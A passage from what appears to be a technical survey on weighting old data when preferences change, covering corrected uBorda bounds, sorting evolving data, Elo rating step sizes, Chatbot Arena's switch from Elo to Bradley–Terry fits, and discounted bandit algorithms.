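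g = Δ/(n−1),

and the corrected condition is

m > log_ρ( 0.5 − [(1−ρ) / √(1−ρ²)] · (n−1)√(0.5 ln(1/δ)) / Δ ).

Apart from the small change from n to n−1, the printed noise term is too small by a factor equal to the memory length, which is 100 at ρ = 0.99. For the top two of the three items, with δ = 5%, the break-even count is 69 rankings. The printed formula gives 71 and the corrected one gives 235, so the printed theorem greatly understates how much noise adds to the break-even count.

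The printed formula is more misleading when the memory is shorter. At ρ = 0.9, it predicts 95% reliability after 12 rankings. Under a normal approximation, the two items are still in the wrong order about 26% of the time after 12 rankings, and this rate never falls below about 7%, however many more arrive. The corrected bound gives no guarantee at this ρ.

The version that Irurozki and colleagues published in September 2021, almost a year after the first, has the same factor in the theorem, as does their manuscript of it. Both versions also present the formula as a minimum number of rankings, but Hoeffding's inequality can only show that a given number of rankings is sufficient, and fewer may be enough.

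### Choosing ρ for a deadline

Theorem 6 in the first version (Theorem 7 in the second) gives the ρ that minimizes the chance of a wrong consensus after a user-chosen number of rankings following a shift. This is a useful way to set ρ because users can specify that number more easily than a gap.

The function to maximise should be the expected difference divided by the noise, but the printed formula multiplies them. For a deadline of m = 20, the printed product is largest near ρ = 0.89. Dividing by the noise term gives exactly the optimum that Irurozki and colleagues report, 0.9295, so they evidently computed a ratio and misprinted it. But their ratio again divides a difference between sums by the noise of averages. This adds a factor of 1/(1−ρ), which grows with the memory length and pushes the optimum towards longer memories.

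With both quantities on the same scale, the function to maximise is

(1 − 2ρ^m) · √((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)).

For m = 20, the maximum is at ρ ≈ 0.884, a memory length of 8.6 rankings instead of 14.2. For long deadlines, the best memory length is about 40% of m, just as the best memory length for two options is about 40% of the shortest recovery time. The best ρ does not depend on Δ, so the user can choose it without knowing how closely voters agree. The reliability of the ranking at the deadline still depends on Δ.

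### The experiment

In the first version, Irurozki and colleagues tested uBorda on simulated rankings of 7 and 10 items. At each shift, one pair of neighbours in the consensus swapped places, and the shifts continued until the consensus had completely reversed. They set θ so that the average distance between a voter's ranking and the consensus was a third of what it would be if voters ranked at random. They compared ρ = 0.8, 0.9295 and 1 over 30 runs, with a recovery target of 20 rankings.

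With ρ = 1, the ordinary Borda count, the error kept growing from shift to shift, and with ρ = 0.8 it fluctuated strongly. The most accurate setting was ρ = 0.9295, with an average error below 0.1 after 20 rankings.

That figure is plausible as a share of all 21 pairs, but it is hard to read as a count of misordered pairs. With seven items and this much noise, φ is about 0.43. Under a normal approximation, even a plain average of 20 fresh rankings would then leave 0.3 pairs in the wrong order on average.

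Irurozki and colleagues repeated the test in 2021 with streams of 300 rankings, 20 per shift, and 10 runs per setting. They added larger jumps in the consensus and rankings drawn from the Plackett–Luce model, in which a voter picks a favourite with probability proportional to each item's weight, then picks again from the rest. They found that forgetting helped in the same way.

They also tried another voting rule, for finding the Condorcet winner, the item that beats every other item in a head-to-head majority vote. With forgetting, the true winner lost some of its nine head-to-head victories at each shift and then regained them, faster but more erratically for smaller ρ. Without forgetting, its number of victories fell at every shift.

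### Why the longer memory did better

The setting 0.9295 did well even though the corrected optimum for a deadline of 20 rankings is 0.884. The experiment did not include 0.884, so it can't show which of the two is better. The corrected optimum applies only to the pair that has just exchanged places, while the reported error covers all pairs. With seven items, a shift reverses one pair and leaves the order of the other 20 unchanged. Old rankings still indicate the correct order for those 20, so the longer memory at 0.9295 helps by reducing noise.

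The table gives the estimated size of this effect for seven items, 20 rankings after a shift. The estimates use a normal approximation and treat all six neighbouring pairs like the top two items. Items further apart in the consensus are rarely in the wrong order.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Swapped pair wrong | Each other neighbouring pair wrong | Expected number wrong, of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
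| 0.8 | 9 | 14% | 14% | 0.82 |
| 0.884 | 16 | 11% | 7% | 0.46 |
| 0.9295 | 27 | 15% | 3% | 0.29 |

Of the three values of ρ, 0.9295 is the worst for the swapped pair, but it gives the lowest total because it leads to far fewer mistakes on the five pairs that did not change. By this estimate, the total is lowest at about ρ = 0.937, but the difference from 0.9295 is negligible. The error in the formula happened to move ρ towards the value that works best for the whole ranking.

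This depends on how much changes at each shift. If every pair reversed at once, all six rows of the ranking would behave like the swapped pair, and 0.884 would be the better choice.

Irurozki and colleagues argue that forgetting also has an advantage over a window of the last m rankings, because it can use infinitely many past rankings to estimate pairs that have not changed. The advantage is smaller than this suggests, since the effective sample size at ρ = 0.9295 is only 27. With a window of exactly 20 rankings, each of the six pairs would be wrong about 5% of the time at the deadline. That is an average of 0.30 wrong pairs, practically the same as with forgetting, and the swapped pair would be wrong a third as often.

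### A guarantee for the whole ranking

Theorem 5 concerns one pair. To cover the whole ranking, the learner can divide the allowed failure probability among the pairs, as it can among the votes of a period. This works even if the errors are not independent.

uBorda sorts items by a single score, so the whole order is right if every item scores better than the one just below it in the true consensus. We therefore need to consider only the n−1 neighbouring pairs, rather than all n(n−1)/2. To extend the condition for one pair to the whole ranking, we replace ln(1/δ) with ln((n−1)/δ) and use the smallest Δ among neighbours. For seven items and δ = 5%, this raises the logarithm from 3.0 to 4.8, whereas including all 21 pairs would raise it to 6.0.

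The number of items affects the bound much more through g = Δ/(n−1). Under the Mallows model, Δ for two neighbours never exceeds 1, so g shrinks roughly as 1/n and the required number of rankings grows with n². For the seven-item experiment with the best forgetting factor, the bound requires about 1,320 rankings to guarantee that the whole order is correct with 95% probability, while a normal approximation gives 76.

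The bound is this loose because Hoeffding's inequality allows for items that jump between first and last place from one ranking to the next, which the Mallows model makes very unlikely. Sima, Rana and Milenkovic (2024) proved in *Federated Aggregation of Mallows Rankings* that an item lands k places from its position in the consensus with probability at most φ^k. From this they derived a guarantee for the ordinary Borda count on a fixed consensus, and the number of rankings it requires grows only with log(n/δ).

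Their result improves the growth rate but has a very large constant. For 10 items, φ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, their condition requires nearly eight million rankings, while Hoeffding's inequality with the full range requires about 1,940 and the normal approximation about 80. By this comparison, their condition requires fewer rankings than Hoeffding's inequality only above roughly 550 items. Their theorem also doesn't cover forgetting or shifts.

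The learner could instead keep a separate weighted vote for each pair. For neighbouring items in the seven-item experiment, this would need about 30% fewer rankings than uBorda under the normal approximation, because a voter who puts two neighbours far apart would no longer count for more than one who puts them side by side. The learner would have to store 21 numbers instead of 7. Unlike uBorda's scores, pairwise majorities also don't always define a ranking, because they can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

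### Larger reorderings

In the 2021 version, Irurozki and colleagues add a corollary for shifts that reverse more than one pair. If a shift moves the consensus by a Kendall distance of d, they multiply the recovery time by d.

This is usually far too cautious, because all pairs recover at the same time. Each reversed pair breaks even as two options with unequal gaps do, with the pair's Δ before and after the shift as the two gaps.

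A complete reversal of the consensus is the largest possible shift, at distance 21 for seven items. On average, uBorda still recovers from it as quickly as from a single swap, because the reversal changes the sign of every Δ but not its size. At ρ = 0.9295, recovery takes 10 rankings.

Moving the last of the seven items to the top is harder to recover from, although the distance is only 6. In the old rankings, the former leader was on average 4.5 places above the newcomer, and in the new ones it is only 0.7 places below. Break-even for this pair takes 28 rankings. This is almost three times as long as for a swap, but less than the corollary's limit of six times.

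The corollary also states that recovery occurs with "arbitrary high probability", but no fixed ρ below one can guarantee this, as was also true for two options.

### When the learner chooses its comparisons

uBorda has to take the rankings that voters submit. A learner that can choose which two items to compare next is able to look for the pairs that have changed. Research on *sorting evolving data* studies this case, usually assuming that every answer is correct. *Optimally Sorting Evolving Data* (2018) sets out the basic model, in which a random pair of neighbours in the true order exchanges places after each comparison. No learner can keep its list exactly right under these conditions. The Kendall distance between the list and the truth is at least proportional to n.

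Simple methods come close to this limit. Giakkoupis, Kiwi and Los (2024), in *Naively Sorting Evolving Data is Optimal and Robust*, analysed a learner that repeatedly picks a random pair of neighbours in its own list and swaps them if they are out of order. They proved that the total displacement of all items stays proportional to n, and that no item is further from its correct position than a constant multiple of log n.

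Alpay and Sarıoğlu (2026), in *Comparison Patrols on Drifting Orders*, replaced the random choice with a fixed route. Their *comparison patrol* moves down the list, compares each item with the next, swaps the two if necessary, and starts again from the top. When the true order changed by an average of one random swap per comparison, the patrol's list of 4,096 items had about 0.55 misordered pairs per item, compared with 1.03 for random checking. The patrol also compares every item at least once in any 2(n−1) steps, which puts a known limit on the age of the information about each item.

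After an abrupt shift, the recovery time depends on L, the largest number of places that any item sits below its correct position. Each complete pass moves every item that is too low up by exactly one place. If nothing else changes, a list of n items is in the correct order after at most (L+1)(n−1) comparisons. For a single swap among seven items, the maximum is 12 comparisons.

The patrol is slow when an item has moved a long way. The alternative is to discard the list and sort from scratch, using a binary search to insert each item. For 4,096 items, this takes at most 45,057 comparisons, or about 11 passes, whatever has changed. Patrolling a list of n items therefore takes fewer comparisons when no item is more than about log₂ n places too low. In one test, Alpay and Sarıoğlu swapped 32 random pairs of distant items. The patrol took 3,544 passes to recover, and sorting from scratch took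 10.6.

The learner doesn't need to know L in advance. It can patrol first, count the swaps in each pass, and rebuild if it hasn't completed a pass without swaps after about 11 passes. If the order doesn't change again after the shift, this never takes much more than twice as long as the faster of the two methods. When the order kept drifting during the recovery, rebuilding lost most of its advantage, because parts of the new list were out of date before it was finished. In the same test with drift added, the patrol took 3,047 passes to return to near its usual error, and the rebuild took 3,554.

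None of these learners needs a forgetting factor. A correct answer about two items replaces all earlier information about their order, so averaging is unnecessary. Noisy answers change this. Suppose a third of the answers are wrong, as they would be if each came from a different voter in the three-item example. Random checking of neighbours then never settles on the true order, even if that order stays fixed. Each check leaves its pair in the right order twice as often as in the wrong one, and the list ends up varying like a single voter's ranking from a Mallows model with φ = 0.5. For seven items, an average of 4.3 of the 21 pairs would be in the wrong order at any time.

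The learner could ask about each pair repeatedly and act on the majority. If a third of the answers are wrong, it needs about 43 answers to order one pair correctly with 99% probability. If the order may change while the learner is collecting answers, it again has to decide how much to count the oldest ones.

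## Elo ratings and the size of the update step

A learner that receives noisy comparisons one at a time can give every option a score and, after each comparison, adjust the scores of the two options compared. The physicist Arpad Elo developed such a system for chess in 1959, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970 (Cortez and Tossounian, 2026, *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*). Football, online games and language-model leaderboards have used it since. Elo's system has an update step, K, but no explicit forgetting factor. Keeping K constant has almost the same effect as multiplying the weight of old results by a fixed number.

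### The update

Suppose players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B. Before they play, the system computes A's expected score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A's actual score, S, is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. After the game,

new R_A = R_A + K(S − E) and new R_B = R_B − K(S − E).

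If K = 32 and players A and B are both rated 1500, a win for A changes their ratings to 1516 and 1484, and A's expected score in the next game is 0.546. If A loses that game, A drops 17.5 points to 1498.5, and B rises to 1501.5. Each player has won once, but B is ahead because B's win is more recent.

Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, derived the Elo update from statistics. One way to fit the Bradley–Terry model to a complete history is to add up an error term for each game and reduce the total in many small steps, each in the direction of steepest decrease. Elo takes a single step after each game, starting from the current ratings and using only that game's error term. They call this arguably the simplest way to track abilities that change with training, age or fatigue, whereas the complete fit assumes that abilities stay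 constant.

### Why a constant step forgets

Let D be the rating difference R_A − R_B. One rating falls by as much as the other rises, so each game changes D by 2K(S − E). Let s be 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, which turns the expected score into 1/(1 + exp(−D/s)). At D = 0 this curve has a slope of 1/(4s), so for players of similar rating E is close to ½ + D/(4s). Substituting this, and recording A's result as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, gives

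new D ≈ (1 − K/(2s))·D + K·result.

With ρ = 1 − K/(2s), this becomes

new D ≈ ρ·D + (1−ρ)·(2s·result),

which is the forgetting update. The rating difference is therefore about 347 times a geometrically weighted average of wins and losses. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to 69 points by this rule and to 70 by the exact formula.

The memory length is 2s/K, or 347/K games. With K = 32, each game between the two players removes 9.2% of the error in their rating difference, so the memory is about 11 games. With K = 10, each game removes 2.9% of the error, and the memory is about 35 games.

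### Where the approximation fails

The expected-score curve is steepest when the rating difference D is 0. When one player is much stronger, the favourite usually wins, as the formula predicts, so each game corrects the ratings less.

| True difference | Favourite's expected score | Memory, K = 32 | Memory, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 11 games | 35 games |
| 200 | 76% | 15 | 48 |
| 400 | 91% | 33 | 105 |
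| 800 | 99% | 277 | 886 |

The same K therefore forgets quickly for close rivals and very slowly for uneven pairs.

The approximation also overstates how fast Elo corrects large errors. Suppose two players are now equally strong but their ratings are 800 points apart. At K = 32, proportional forgetting would reduce the gap by 74 points in the next game, but the actual average reduction is 31. Reducing the gap to 100 points takes about 30 games instead of 22. No game can change the gap by more than 2K, so a very large error shrinks by a roughly constant amount per game, not by a constant fraction. Cortez and Tossounian point out that the time to return from a distant starting point therefore grows in proportion to the distance.

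The calculation assumes that the two players only play each other. If a player instead meets many opponents whose ratings are right on average, only that player's rating moves to correct the error. The memory is then twice as long, about 695/K of the player's own games, or 22 games at K = 32 and 70 at K = 10.

### Speed and noise

Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, gives two simple formulas for a player who meets many opponents. The error in the player's expected rating falls to about 37% of its initial size after

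4s/K

of that player's games, and once the rating has settled, its variance is about

sK/2.

Doubling K halves the convergence time and doubles the variance. As a rule of thumb, a rating has converged on average after two or three times 4s/K games.

Szczecinski tested the formulas on 30 simulated players, matched at random, whose true ratings had a standard deviation of about 123 points. He compared a constant K of 60 with a step chosen at random from 10, 20 and 30, and ran the simulation 200 times.

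| | K = 60 | K = 10, 20 or 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Games per player to converge | 23–35 | 70–104 |
| Variance, formula | 5,220 | 1,740 |
| Variance, simulation | 5,807 | 1,762 |
| Standard deviation, simulation | 76 points | 42 points |

When the step is random, the formulas use its average, 20. The variance they predicted was accurate to within about 1% in that case, but 10% too low for K = 60.

Because of this noise, a small rating lead is weak evidence that one player is better than another. If the errors of two ratings are independent, the difference between the ratings has a standard deviation of √(Ks). Szczecinski suggests requiring a lead of at least that size before calling one player better, and the lead then reflects a real advantage about 84% of the time. The threshold is 102 points for K = 60 and 59 for K = 20. (Szczecinski's text has 90 points for K = 20, and 35–50 games to converge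 for K = 60, but neither figure follows from his formulas.) In FIDE's list of March 2026, neighbours among the top 20 were less than 20 points apart, while the threshold is 53 points even at K = 16. Draws make results less variable. If half the games between equals end in draws, the threshold falls from 53 to about 37 points, still more than the gaps between those neighbours.

Noisy ratings also make predictions overconfident. At K = 60, the predictions in the simulation fitted best when Szczecinski divided rating differences by 1.45. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76% under the standard formula and 69% after this correction. At K = 20, the best divisor was 1.13, and the correction did not noticeably improve the predictions.

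Slow convergence matters most for players who compete rarely. Szczecinski applied his method to six years of FIFA's men's football ranking and found that the ratings of most national teams had not converged. FIFA uses a scale of 600 instead of 400, which makes convergence slower for the same K. With an average step of 25, a team would need 83 to 125 matches for its rating to converge, which would take at least eight years at ten matches a year.

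### Recovering from a reversal

Because Elo is nearly a forgetting average, the recovery times for a single reversed preference also apply to it. Suppose A and B play only each other, and A used to win 60% of the games but now wins 40%. The table uses the normal approximation and a 5% failure probability.

| K | Memory | Break-even | Wrong order once settled | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
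| 32 | 11 | 8 games | 18% | never |
| 20 | 17 | 12 | 12% | never |
| 10 | 35 | 24 | 4.6% | 149 games |
| 7 | 50 | 35 | 2.1% | 117 |
| 4 | 87 | 60 | 0.4% | 142 |

According to Cortez and Tossounian, K in chess typically lies between 10 and 40. For most of that range, ratings are too noisy to order these two players with 95% reliability, however many games they play. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that reliability only when the memory is longer than 75 games, which here means K below about 4.6. Chess organisers may reasonably accept the noise, since a rating that is 50 points off still produces fairly even pairings. A learner that has to identify which of two options people prefer needs a smaller step.

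### What is proved for fixed skills

The approximations above apply to one pair of players, or to one player among many, and assume that ratings are close to their true values. A proof for a whole league is harder because an error in one player's rating affects the ratings of all that player's opponents.

Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, proved that Elo works when true skills never change. They studied a version that caps the ratings after each game, and compared two runs with different starting ratings but the same pairings and results. The expected squared distance between the two sets of ratings shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per game, so the influence of the starting ratings fades geometrically.

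The settled ratings are still noisy and slightly biased. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti showed that the variance and the squared bias are both at most proportional to the step. Averaging the ratings over time reduces the noise but leaves the bias. Choosing a smaller step when more games are available can make both small. If skills are fixed, the best step therefore tends to zero as the number of games grows, and the best memory length grows without limit.

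Cortez and Tossounian proved geometric convergence without the cap on ratings. They also showed that the average error of a settled rating is at most proportional to √K for small steps, and their simulations of two players followed this rule closely.

Neither proof covers skills that change. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti ask in their conclusion whether one could prove that Elo tracks such changes, and Cortez and Tossounian list variable strengths as an open problem.

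### A theorem for changing skills

Zanetti (2026), in *Matrix Concentration Inequalities for Time-Inhomogeneous Markov Chains*, proved a tracking result for this case. He measures ratings in units of s, so his step η is K/s, and K = 32 corresponds to η = 0.18. His theorem makes several assumptions:

- Results follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true ratings of the moment, which always lie between −M and M. The system knows M and caps its own ratings accordingly.
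- The true ratings and the choice of pairings may change at random, but not in response to the results. A player may improve through training but not gain confidence from a win.
- The pairings connect the whole league. A number λ measures how well they do so, and it is small if the players form groups that rarely meet.
- Differences between possible states of the league fade on average by at least a fixed fraction per step, and η is at most half that fraction. This excludes true ratings that wander without any pull back towards a common pattern.

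Let Δ be an upper limit on the expected change in the true ratings from one game to the next. Zanetti measures this change by the sum of the squared changes plus 4M times the sum of the absolute changes. Let κ = ηλe^(−4M)/8, which is a lower limit on the fraction of the squared error that Elo removes per game. After t games, the expected squared distance between the Elo ratings and the true ratings is at most

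(1−κ)^(t−1) × (initial squared distance) + Δ/κ + 2η²/κ.

The initial error fades geometrically. The term Δ/κ covers the lag behind the moving ratings, and 2η²/κ covers the noise of individual results. Since κ is proportional to η, a larger step reduces the lag and increases the noise. The sum of the two is smallest at

η = √(Δ/2),

so the best step is of the order of the square root of the change per game. In contrast to the case of fixed skills, it does not tend to zero as games accumulate.

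This step minimises an upper bound on the error, but a different step may minimise the error itself. For two players of similar strength, the linear approximation gives the error directly. If their true rating difference takes independent random steps with a standard deviation of q points per game, the variance of the error is s(K + q²/K), which is smallest at K = q. If the difference instead moves steadily by v points per game, the best step is 2(sv²)^(1/3), or about 11 for a drift of one point per game. The best step is therefore proportional to q for random changes and to v^(2/3) for steady drift. Zanetti's bound gives a step that grows with the square root of the change, because his proof allows every change to move the true ratings directly away from the Elo ratings and allows the existing error to be as large as the cap permits.

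The theorem's constants are also pessimistic. For two equal players and M = 1, which limits ratings to 174 points either side of the average, κ is more than 200 times smaller than the rate at which the squared error actually shrinks. The theorem shows how lag and noise depend on the step size, but a recovery time calculated from it would be far too long.

The bound above concerns the average error. Zanetti also gives a bound that holds with high probability at a given moment, but it has an extra term proportional to the largest possible one-step change in the true ratings or the pairings, divided by √κ. An abrupt shift makes that term large, so this bound is useful only for gradual drift. Another of his theorems allows occasional abrupt changes, provided that the expected change per game stays small. It compares the Elo ratings with the true ratings, both averaged over the same long period,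 so it does not show how soon after a shift the current ranking is right. If skills are stable after a single shift, one can count games from the shift and apply the bound on the average error. Its first term then describes how the error caused by the shift fades.

### Using the moves as well as the result

Another way to speed up Elo is to extract more information from each game. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026) did this in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* with *DD-Elo*, named after the drift-diffusion model. Psychologists use that model to describe how people accumulate evidence before a decision.

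A chess program measures how much worse each move is than the best one available. DD-Elo compares this difference with what is normal for a player of that rating and adds the result to a running total. Good moves by the player raise the total, and good moves by the opponent lower it. Each time the total reaches an upper or lower threshold, DD-Elo records a fixed bonus or penalty.

DD-Elo combines the bonuses and penalties into a correction, which it adds to the ordinary Elo rating. After every game, it multiplies the old correction by a fixed factor below one before adding the new evidence, so the influence of older evidence shrinks geometrically. This also limits the gap between the DD-Elo rating and the ordinary one.

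Zhou and colleagues tested DD-Elo on games from January 2019 on the chess site Lichess, using players with at least 100 rated games and leaving out the fastest time controls. They looked for periods in which a player's smoothed Elo rating rose or fell steadily. DD-Elo reached the same rating levels an average of 0.28 games earlier than Elo (median 0.20). The correction matched the direction of the trend only 53% of the time, but it tended to be larger when it did, and on average 74% of the total adjustment was in the direction of the trend.

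A lead of 0.28 games is very small compared with Elo's lag. At K = 20, a rating trails a steady trend by about 35 of the player's games. Raising K from 20 to 20.2 would shorten that lag by about as much as DD-Elo does and add only 1% to the variance. Zhou and colleagues did not compare DD-Elo with Elo at a larger K, so their results do not show whether using move quality gives a better trade-off between speed and noise than raising K.

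### Why Chatbot Arena gave up Elo

The research group LMSYS started Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two language models, with Elo ratings in May 2023. That December the site switched to a Bradley–Terry fit to all votes, as LMSYS announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023).

*Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration in which replaying the same votes in reverse order substantially changed the models' ratings. With a constant step size, the forward run mostly reflects the newest votes and the reverse run the oldest, so the two runs give almost independent estimates. At K = 32, noise alone would typically make these estimates differ by about 75 points for each model, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that voters had changed their minds.

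Arena's operators first looked for a step size K that kept ratings stable but still let new models rise quickly. The US Chess Federation handles this tradeoff by using smaller steps for players with more games. Arena instead shuffled the votes 1,000 times and computed Elo ratings for each order. Averaging over random orders gives old and new votes the same influence, so Arena had stopped forgetting old votes even before it stopped using Elo. The shuffled runs also produced confidence intervals that were too wide, because they measured the noise of a single Elo run instead of the uncertainty of the average.

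Arena justifies the change by two differences from chess. It has the complete record of votes, so it does not need a method that updates two ratings at a time. Most language models are also static, since a model with fixed weights does not improve with practice. If models are static, discarding old votes wastes data. By December 2023 the site had more than 130,000 votes on about 45 models, or roughly 5,800 per model. An Elo rating at K = 32 is as noisy as one estimated from 43 votes, and even K = 4 is equivalent to only about 350 votes.

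Arena found that the new method gave almost the same ranking as the shuffled Elo runs. The biggest improvement was in the confidence intervals, which are now wider for models with few votes.

The operators also had to decide what counts as one model. They had previously combined all votes on GPT-4, although OpenAI's service had switched from the March version to the June version on June 27. When they separated the two, the March version rated 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that voters would choose the older one 57% of the time. Separating them was equivalent to restarting the estimate at a known shift. But the two versions had collected their votes at different times, so a change in the site's visitors or in the competing models could also have caused the difference. The operators therefore brought the March version back to Arena, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new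 votes.

In June 2026 the leaderboard still based its ratings on all votes. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the code behind all of the site's leaderboards, describes a Bradley–Terry fit that gives extra weight to models with fewer votes, but it describes no weighting by the age of a vote. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that the weights compensate for how often the site selects each model, and that the site can retire models from voting. A retired model keeps its old votes but gets no new ones, so its place relative to newer models depends on comparisons with models that faced both.

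This is a sensible choice as long as models and preferences stay the same. Voters on the site became harder to please, but Chen and colleagues found no trend in 2024 in how often the stronger of two unchanged models won. The greater risk is that a provider will change a commercial model without notice, which Arena acknowledges can happen. Suppose such a model has 20,000 votes and its true rating then drops by 49 points. After 5,000 more votes, the combined fit will have moved by only about 10 points. Elo at K = 32 would cover most of the distance within 65 votes, but its rating would fluctuate with a standard deviation of 53 points, too much to reliably show a drop of that size. If the operators knew the date of the change and started a new entry for the model, 1,000 votes would give an estimate of its new rating with a standard error of about 11 points.

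## Discounted bandits and a router for language models

Chatbot Arena can collect votes on weak models because its purpose is to rank models. A news site that shows each visitor one headline can't experiment as freely, because a dull headline loses a click, and the site gets no data on the headlines it didn't show. Statisticians call this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. In each round, the learner picks one of several options and sees the reward for that option only, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

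This *bandit feedback* limits what forgetting can achieve. When voters submit full rankings, each ranking gives information about every item, so new data replace old data as the old data fade. In a bandit problem, an option that the learner has stopped picking produces no new data. If that option improves, the learner's estimate of it stays low, however fast old observations fade. To detect the improvement, the learner has to keep trying options that look worse, and most of these trials earn less reward than the option that looks best would have.

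*Dynamic regret* is the sum, over all rounds, of the difference in expected reward between the best option in that round and the option the learner picks. A wrong pick counts the same whether the learner was experimenting or had missed a change.

### Discounted UCB

UCB-1 ("upper confidence bound") is a standard method when rewards never change. The learner adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus after t rounds is √(ξ ln t / N), where N is the number of times the learner has tried the option and ξ is a constant. The learner therefore picks an option either because it has done well or because there is little evidence about it.

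Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári added forgetting to this method in 2006, and Garivier and Moulines analysed the result, *discounted UCB*. The learner keeps a discounted count and a discounted total reward for each option. Each round has four steps:

1. Divide each option's total by its count N to get its discounted mean.
2. Add the bonus 2√(ξ ln n / N), where n is the sum of all the counts, and pick the option with the highest result.
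3. Multiply every count and every total by ρ.
4. Add 1 to the count of the chosen option and add its reward to its total.

The options share the memory length, because their counts add up to at most that length. The bonus includes a factor of 2 so that half of it covers random noise and the other half covers the bias from observations made before a change.

While the learner does not choose an option, the option's total and count shrink by the same factor, so its discounted mean does not change. Its bonus grows, doubling in about 138 rounds at ρ = 0.99. Forgetting therefore makes the learner try a neglected option again, but does not itself correct the option's estimate.

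These trials take up many rounds. Suppose one option gives an average reward of 0.5 and another gives 0.3, with ρ = 0.9975 and ξ = 1/2. The two totals are equal when the learner tries the worse option in about a fifth of all rounds, and that share stays the same for as long as the learner runs. By round 10,000, UCB-1 tries the worse option only about once in 550 rounds.

### The regret bound and the choice of ρ

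Suppose that the expected rewards change Υ times in T rounds and stay constant in between. Garivier and Moulines proved that the expected number of rounds in which the learner picks a given option when it is not the best is at most

a·T(1−ρ)·ln(1/(1−ρ)) + b·Υ/(1−ρ)·ln(1/(1−ρ)).

A longer memory reduces the first term, which comes from trying inferior options, and increases the second, which comes from reacting late to changes. For long memories, b is close to 1. The factor a grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap between the option and the best one while the option is inferior.

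Their recommended setting is 1−ρ = √(Υ/T)/4, which gives a memory length of 4√(T/Υ), where T/Υ is the average time between changes. If rewards change once every 10,000 rounds, the memory should be 400 rounds, and if they change once every million, it should be 4,000. With this setting, the number of wrong picks grows no faster than √(ΥT)·ln T. If changes occur at a constant rate, the regret bound grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per round may not shrink.

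The best memory length for a single reversed preference depended on the gap, Δ. This rule uses only the frequency of changes, because the learner doesn't know Δ. Minimising the bound exactly would also lengthen the memory roughly in proportion to 1/Δ.

The bound describes growth rates and is far too loose to predict a particular run. For 10,000 rounds with ρ = 0.9975 and an option that is always at least 0.2 worse than the best, the first term alone exceeds 80,000 wrong picks, even with ξ just above 1/2, as low as the theorem allows. With three options, the proof also allows for about 2,600 rounds of wrong picks after every change.

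### Why some loss is unavoidable

No learner can do much better in general. Garivier and Moulines divide the T rounds into equal blocks and let the worst option become the best during one block, chosen at random. A learner that rarely tries this option will probably not notice the change before the block ends. If a learner's expected regret is R when nothing changes, its expected regret when one block changes is at least proportional to T/R.

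When rewards are stable, UCB-1's regret R grows only as ln T, which is excellent. Its regret in the changed game is therefore at least of order T/ln T, which is almost the worst possible. For any learner, the larger of the regrets in the stable and changed games is at least of order √T. With a fixed number of changes, discounted UCB's regret is within a factor of ln T of this lower bound.

Garivier and Moulines also analysed *sliding-window UCB*, which computes the counts and means from only the last w rounds. With w = 2√(T ln T / Υ), its bound is √(ΥT ln T). This is smaller than the bound for discounted UCB by a factor of √(ln T), or about 3 at 10,000 rounds.

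In their simulations, the two methods performed almost equally well. One simulation had 10,000 rounds and three options. The first option had an average reward of 0.5 and the second 0.3. The third averaged 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it averaged 0.9. UCB-1 detected the improvement quickly, because it had seldom tried the third option and that option's bonus was still large. It took a very long time to return to the first option afterwards. After 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9, the plain average of the third option stays above 0.5 for about 8,000 more rounds, though the bonus makes UCB-1 switch back somewhat sooner. With ρ = 0.9975, the discounted mean falls below 0.5 after about 640 rounds.

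### Options described by features

A shop with a million products can't try each one regularly. It can instead describe each product by a list of d numbers, its *features*, and learn how much each feature contributes to the reward. A click on one crime novel then raises the predicted reward of other crime novels. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, used this approach in an algorithm called *D-LinUCB*. It assumes that an option with features a has expected reward a·θ_t, where θ_t is a list of feature weights that can change over time.

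D-LinUCB estimates these weights by least squares, with the error of each past prediction multiplied by a power of ρ. After seeing reward x for an option with features a, it updates a d × d matrix V and a list b:

new V = ρ·V + aaᵀ + (1−ρ)λI, and new b = ρ·b + x·a.

The estimate of θ_t is V⁻¹b. In the update of V, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps V invertible. Without the last term in that update, discounting would shrink λ's contribution to V along with that of the old data. If every option has the single feature 1, the estimate is essentially the earlier discounted mean. The learner adds a bonus to each option's predicted reward in proportion to the prediction's uncertainty, then picks the option with the highest total.

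Multiplying V by ρ also discards information about features that have not come up recently, which PEARL avoids by forgetting in only some directions.

Russac and colleagues compared D-LinUCB with a learner that never forgets, one that uses a sliding window, and one that tries to detect changes. In a simulation with two features, θ jumped three times in 6,000 rounds. The change-detecting learner caught the first jump in 95 of 100 runs, the second in none and the third in 6. When θ instead rotated gradually by 90 degrees over 3,000 rounds, it detected no change. D-LinUCB and the sliding-window learner followed both kinds of change with some delay.

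Another experiment simulated clicks based on advertising data from the company Criteo, with 50 features, and reversed the sign of 60% of the weights after 4,000 rounds. Before the reversal, the learner that never forgets did better than D-LinUCB, because it used all the data. After the reversal, D-LinUCB recovered much faster.

### Noise and tracking

The estimation error of a forgetting learner has two parts. Let a_s be the features of the option picked in round s, η_s the noise in its reward, and w_s the current weight of that round. Then

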